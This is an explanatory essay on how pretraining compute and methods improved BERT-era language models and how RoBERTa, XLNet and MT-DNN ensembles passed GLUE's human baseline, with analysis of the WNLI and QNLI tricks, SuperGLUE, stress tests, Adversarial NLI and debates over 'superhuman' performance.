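| BERT-Large | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 84.0 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps, 160GB | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 87.9 |
| BERT-Large, retrained by Clark and colleagues | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 87.2 |
| ELECTRA, 400,000 steps | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 88.9 |
| XLNet, January 2020 version | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 89.1 |
| ELECTRA, 1.75 million steps | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 89.5 |

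The retrained BERT gained 3.2 points from less than four times the compute, which confirms that the original was undertrained. After that, more compute helped less. RoBERTa's last fivefold increase added one point, while ELECTRA gained 1.8 points by changing the objective, with no extra compute. Most of that gain came from learning from every token instead of the masked 15%. In tests on smaller models, Clark and colleagues found that this added about two points, while removing the mask symbols, one of the faults XLNet was meant to fix, added only 0.2.

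Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) had meanwhile run a much wider set of comparisons for their T5 model, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The broad type of training objective affected the average GLUE score, which was 83.0 for restoring masked text, 80.7 for predicting the continuation of a text and 73.2 for unscrambling shuffled words. Variants of masking differed by only a point or two. They also compared ways of using four times the compute. From a baseline of 83.3, training four times as long raised the score to 85.3, a model four times the size raised it to 85.9, and doubling both raised it to 86.2. Longer training helped, as it had for RoBERTa, but using some or all of the extra compute on a larger model helped more.

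T5 also helps answer the question that RoBERTa's data experiment left open. When Raffel and colleagues cut the training text so that the model had to repeat it, GLUE scores fell by 0.4 points with 64 passes and by almost four with 1,024. RoBERTa's 16GB run made roughly 100 passes over its text and would have made more than 500 if extended to 500,000 steps. The extra text probably mattered more in the 500,000-step run than its tiny effect at 100,000 steps suggests.

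The scaling laws that followed turned such comparisons into formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many left-to-right models and found that the loss falls as a power of the compute *C*, provided that it is well divided between model size and training:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model and stopping its training well before it had learned all it could.

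In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected how compute was divided between model size and training text. They trained over 400 models, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla used about as much compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the older division as the one big mistake in a field that otherwise kept its settings close to optimal, and suggests that it went unnoticed because it did little harm until training runs became huge.

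By this standard RoBERTa was far from undertrained. It processed about 2.1 trillion tokens with 355 million parameters, or nearly 6,000 tokens per parameter. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter its compute would have suited a model of about 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The rule comes from left-to-right models trained on mostly fresh text, so it transfers only loosely to a masked model that repeats its corpus, but the mismatch is far too large for those differences to explain. RoBERTa showed that a model of BERT's size could keep improving, but not that longer training was the best use of the compute. The improvement is still useful to anyone who wants a small model that takes little compute to run.

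### Compute and algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Within a year, ELECTRA matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the compute. Researchers now estimate such savings for the whole field by measuring how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, starts from a 2024 estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, including training after pretraining. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.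 The comparison between ELECTRA and RoBERTa would have the same problem if RoBERTa's training was unusually inefficient.

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, by contrast, describes AI progress as dominated by scale.

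The two views are closer than they seem. Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations is still about 30,000 times what RoBERTa used. Over the seven years since RoBERTa, efficiency gains of threefold a year would compound to about 2,000-fold, and gains of sixfold a year to about 280,000-fold. On these rough figures, compute and algorithms have each multiplied what a training run can achieve by thousands or more, but the estimates for algorithms vary too widely to tell which contributed more.

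The contributions of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so the credit given to the algorithm depends on the scale of the measurement. RoBERTa's fresh masks may be a modest example, since they were useless at BERT's training length and were adopted for longer runs. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that find better algorithms, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this link in their forecasts in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

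Pretraining has kept improving, whatever the mix of compute and methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on held-out material from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation of the title claim in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. But a trend over time can't show whether the gain came from compute or methods.

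A better loss also doesn't always mean a more capable model. In RoBERTa's batch-size test, the model trained with batches of 8,000 had a clearly lower perplexity than the one trained with batches of 256 but did no better on MNLI. Pretraining loss is an even weaker guide to capability now that developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's data show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149.

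## How the average passed 87.1, and what later tests showed

Better pretraining raised XLNet's and RoBERTa's scores across GLUE, but it only partly explains how three systems passed the human baseline within seven weeks. All three entries were ensembles that used special methods for individual tasks, and none would have passed without the method for the pronoun task WNLI.

### Three ensembles in seven weeks

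In late May 2019 the best system, BigBird, was 3.2 points below the human baseline of 87.1. On 6 June a new version of MT-DNN scored 87.6, half a point above the baseline. Microsoft (2019) reported that the next best entry that day scored 86.3. XLNet followed with 88.4 on 19 June, and RoBERTa had reached 88.5 by 25 July.

RoBERTa's entry combined five to seven fine-tuned models for each task. Neither the XLNet paper nor the RoBERTa paper gives a GLUE test score for a single model, so it is unclear whether a single XLNet or RoBERTa model would have passed 87.1. On SQuAD, an ensemble of seven BERT-Large models had scored 0.9 F1 points higher than a single one. If ensembling added the same amount on GLUE, single versions of both models would have scored slightly above 87.1, but it may have added more on GLUE's small tasks, where fine-tuning is less stable.

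A single XLNet model beat the human score on SQuAD 1.1, the version of the question-answering test in which every question has an answer. Yang and colleagues report that it matched the expected answer exactly on 89.9% of the questions, compared with 82.3% for people. That human score comes from checking one crowdworker's answer against the answers of others. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that this method probably underestimates people.

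The next record on GLUE, 89.4 in September, also came from an ensemble. *ALBERT* (2019) describes choosing the ensemble's members from 6 to 17 candidates per task. The earliest single model known to have passed 87.1 is Google's T5, in October 2019. Raffel and colleagues report 88.5 for a version with 2.8 billion parameters and 90.3 for one with 11 billion. Their 770-million-parameter version, about twice the size of BERT-Large, scored just below the baseline at 86.4. Ensembles and large models both use more computation per answer, and Raffel and colleagues thought that ALBERT's ensemble probably needed more computation to run than their largest model.

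### Where the models led and where they trailed

| Task | People | MT-DNN | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
| MRPC (F1) | 86.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| STS-B (Pearson correlation) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 80.4 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
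| RTE | 93.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| **GLUE score** | **87.1** | **87.6** | **88.4** | **88.5** |

(The table gives one metric for MRPC, STS-B and QQP, so the columns do not average exactly to the GLUE score.)

All three systems scored higher than people on four tasks and lower on five. They scored lower on all three tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, RTE and WNLI), and their largest leads were on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. On CoLA they beat the crowdworkers but not the five linguistics students, who had scored 71.3.

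The models' leads over the crowdworkers on QQP and MRPC partly reflect how little practice the workers had with the labels. Nangia and Bowman measured roughly how many training examples BERT needed to overtake the workers. On QQP, BERT's accuracy was 77.8 with 1,000 examples and 82.2 with 5,000, compared with 80.4 for the workers. On MRPC, it was 78.5 with 1,000 examples and 85.4 with the full 3,700, compared with 80.8 for the workers.

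If the crowdworkers had matched BigBird's May results on QQP and MRPC, the human baseline average would have been 89.0, and neither XLNet nor RoBERTa would have passed it. People with a few thousand practice examples might well have matched BigBird, though nobody tested this.

### Ranking nouns for WNLI

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, got past 65.1 on WNLI, the score for always giving the same answer, by turning the task into one that resembles BERT's pretraining. Take the sentence "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large". Their program hides the word "it", and BERT estimates how well "the trophy" and "the suitcase" would each fill the gap. If $c_1$ is the right noun, $c_2$ the wrong one and *s* the sentence, fine-tuning minimises

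$$L = -\log P(c_1 \mid s) + \alpha \max\bigl(0,\ \log P(c_2 \mid s) - \log P(c_1 \mid s) + \beta\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual masked-word loss. The second is a penalty that disappears only when the right noun scores higher than the wrong one by at least the margin *β*. Kocijan and colleagues set *β* to 0.2, so the right noun has to be at least about 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one. They set *α* to 20, which gives the second term far more weight than the first.

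To answer a WNLI item, the program finds the pronoun by matching the second sentence against the first and treats the other nouns as alternative candidates. It answers "follows" only if the noun in the second sentence is the most probable candidate.

With this format but no extra training, BERT-Large scored 65.8, one item better than the constant answer. It reached 71.9 after fine-tuning on about 1,300 pronoun problems from an easier dataset. Kocijan and colleagues also generated 2.4 million training sentences by hiding repeated nouns in Wikipedia text, and BERT-Large scored 74.7 after fine-tuning on both sets. They believed this was the first model to beat the constant answer.

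XLNet and RoBERTa used the same loss and scored 90.4 and 89.0. RoBERTa trained on less than half of the task's few hundred training examples, because the loss works only with examples that name the right noun. Microsoft's own method, which compares the meaning of the pronoun with that of each candidate noun, raised MT-DNN's score from 65.1 to 89.0. MT-DNN was built on BERT-Large, so a score near 90 did not require XLNet's or RoBERTa's pretraining.

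Raising the WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0 adds 2.7 points to the GLUE score. The next table shows GLUE scores without that gain, first with the models' WNLI scores set back to 65.1 and then with WNLI left out for both the models and the human baseline.

| | GLUE score | With WNLI at 65.1 | Without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | n/a | 85.9 |
| BigBird, May | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| MT-DNN, June | 87.6 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
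| XLNet | 88.4 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| RoBERTa | 88.5 | 85.8 | 88.4 |

If the three systems had scored 65.1 on WNLI, none would have passed the human baseline. If WNLI is excluded, all three beat the baseline by more than they do on the official score, but BigBird had already matched it on that measure in May. The official average therefore passed the baseline on 6 June more because a formatting problem on 146 test items had been solved than because systems had suddenly become better at reading English. The order of the top two systems is just as fragile. XLNet got two more WNLI items right than RoBERTa, a difference worth 0.15 points on the GLUE score, which is more than RoBERTa's overall lead of 0.1.

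### Ranking answers for QNLI

On QNLI, the crowdworkers judged each pair of question and sentence separately, as BERT did. XLNet and RoBERTa compared candidate sentences for the same question and marked only the best one as containing the answer. This is easier because the system doesn't have to decide how good a match must be to count as an answer. RoBERTa's developers acknowledged that this made the task much simpler and meant their result could not be compared with BERT's.

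XLNet scored 93.9 and RoBERTa 94.7 on the development set, where they classified each pair separately. With ranking and ensembles, they scored 98.6 and 98.9 on the test set. The difference of four to five points adds about half a point to the GLUE score, so both systems would have passed 87.1 without it.

### SuperGLUE and its human baseline

GLUE's creators had started on a harder replacement, *SuperGLUE*, before the baseline fell. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) began with about 30 proposals from other researchers. They dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. Two of the eight tasks they chose came from GLUE: RTE and a new version of the pronoun task without the misleading overlap between training and development sets. Others involve longer texts. In an example from one of these, the system has to work out from a paragraph about a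 birthday party whether a sick friend recovered.

The human baseline was 89.8, again mostly from crowdworkers, about 18 points above the best version of BERT, which scored 71.5. RoBERTa reached 84.6 within months, and T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019. In January 2021 VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena had become the first to pass the baseline. DeBERTa scored 90.3, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). It had 1.5 billion parameters and, like RoBERTa, used masked language modelling.

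The average again combined large leads with remaining weaknesses. T5 beat people by more than six points on a reading task called MultiRC, but was still more than five points behind them on working out what pronouns refer to and on choosing the cause or effect of an event. Raffel and colleagues suspected that the scoring of the reading tasks favoured machines. SuperGLUE also has a diagnostic set that does not count towards the average. It tests, for example, whether a model recognises that "I ate pizza with olives" implies "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not imply "I ate some friends". Bowman noted in his 2019 talk that T5 was ten points behind people on this set.

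In the same talk, Bowman doubted that anyone could soon build another benchmark of this type, and asked whether models were improving faster than researchers' ability to write hard tests. Ho and colleagues' 2025 common scale avoids part of this problem, because comparing models over several years no longer depends on a single test that models have already mastered.

### Stress tests and adversarial questions

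Models can also do well on a benchmark by learning patterns that hold only in its kind of data. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) fine-tuned three models on MNLI, then altered the development set without changing the correct answers. For example, they added "and false is not true" to "He ran like an athlete".

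| Change to the MNLI examples | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| One spelling error in the second sentence | 79.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| "and true is true" five times in the first sentence | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| "and true is true" once in the second sentence | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| "and false is not true" in the second sentence | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 |

Padding in the first sentence and misspellings had little effect on the models' accuracy, but a few empty words in the second sentence lowered it by up to 31 points. Oddly, when Aspillaga and colleagues repeated "and true is true" up to five times in the second sentence, XLNet's accuracy recovered almost to its original level. With the negation added, XLNet mostly labeled sentences that followed from the first as undecided, while RoBERTa mostly made the opposite error. The two models had evidently learned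 different rules for the task, although their MNLI scores were nearly equal.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) used people to find such weaknesses. A crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, and wrote sentences until the model gave the wrong answer or the worker ran out of tries. Other people then checked the label. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the next two.

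| Model and fine-tuning data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary examples | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary and adversarial examples | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet, ordinary and adversarial examples | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

Random guessing would score about 33 on each round. For rounds 2 and 3, the writers chose examples that RoBERTa got wrong, so XLNet's lead there is not evidence that it was the better model. In round 1, where the writers targeted BERT, RoBERTa was ahead by six points.

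Training on the adversarial examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1 to 80.6 on a stress test of simple arithmetic, but only from 61.9 to 62.2 on the negation test. The arithmetic failures were therefore at least partly due to a lack of suitable training examples, while the negation failures needed some other remedy.

### Bowman's reply

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) criticizes the way other researchers used results like these. A model scores zero on a test set made only of examples it got wrong, however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly. RoBERTa's 22.1 in round 3 therefore reflects how the test was built and cannot show how often the model fails on ordinary text. The writers' success rates are more informative because they count every attempt. Writers fooled BERT in 18% of attempts and RoBERTa in 8% to 9%, with other people confirming the label each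 time.

Bowman also objects that researchers cite the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. A well-known 2017 experiment inserted misleading sentences into SQuAD passages, and the F1 of the best system tested fell from 81 to 39 on the harder of two versions. Later papers cited this as a weakness of current systems, although XLNet-Base had meanwhile scored 69 on the same version. Bowman sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found that none covered a model newer than summer 2019. Five covered only BERT, which did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

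Aspillaga and colleagues applied the same changes to the whole development set, so the objection about selected failures does not apply to their stress tests. The tests are good evidence that XLNet and RoBERTa were brittle while both were above the human baseline. But the results are for 2019 models and don't show what models of 2026 can do.

### What "superhuman" meant

By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on GLUE and 8th on SuperGLUE. Declerck and colleagues argued that these rankings did not justify calling the systems superhuman. The benchmarks compared systems with whichever workers the organisers had hired, whereas IBM's Deep Blue had played the world chess champion. The workers who produced SuperGLUE's human scores earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour on tasks where the pay was known. On MultiRC, where it was unknown, people got 18% of the yes-or-no judgements wrong.

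Declerck and colleagues also object that people answered only a sample of the test items while systems answered all of them. This objection is weaker for GLUE, because a random sample makes the human score less precise without biasing it downward. It matters more for SuperGLUE, where many of the human scores are based on 100 items. A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of three points, so DeBERTa's half-point lead in the average was too small to show that it had overtaken the crowdworkers.

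Errors in the official labels put people at a disadvantage. According to one SuperGLUE passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes. A careful reader would answer no and be marked wrong, but a model may learn to give the official answer if the training set contains similar mistakes.
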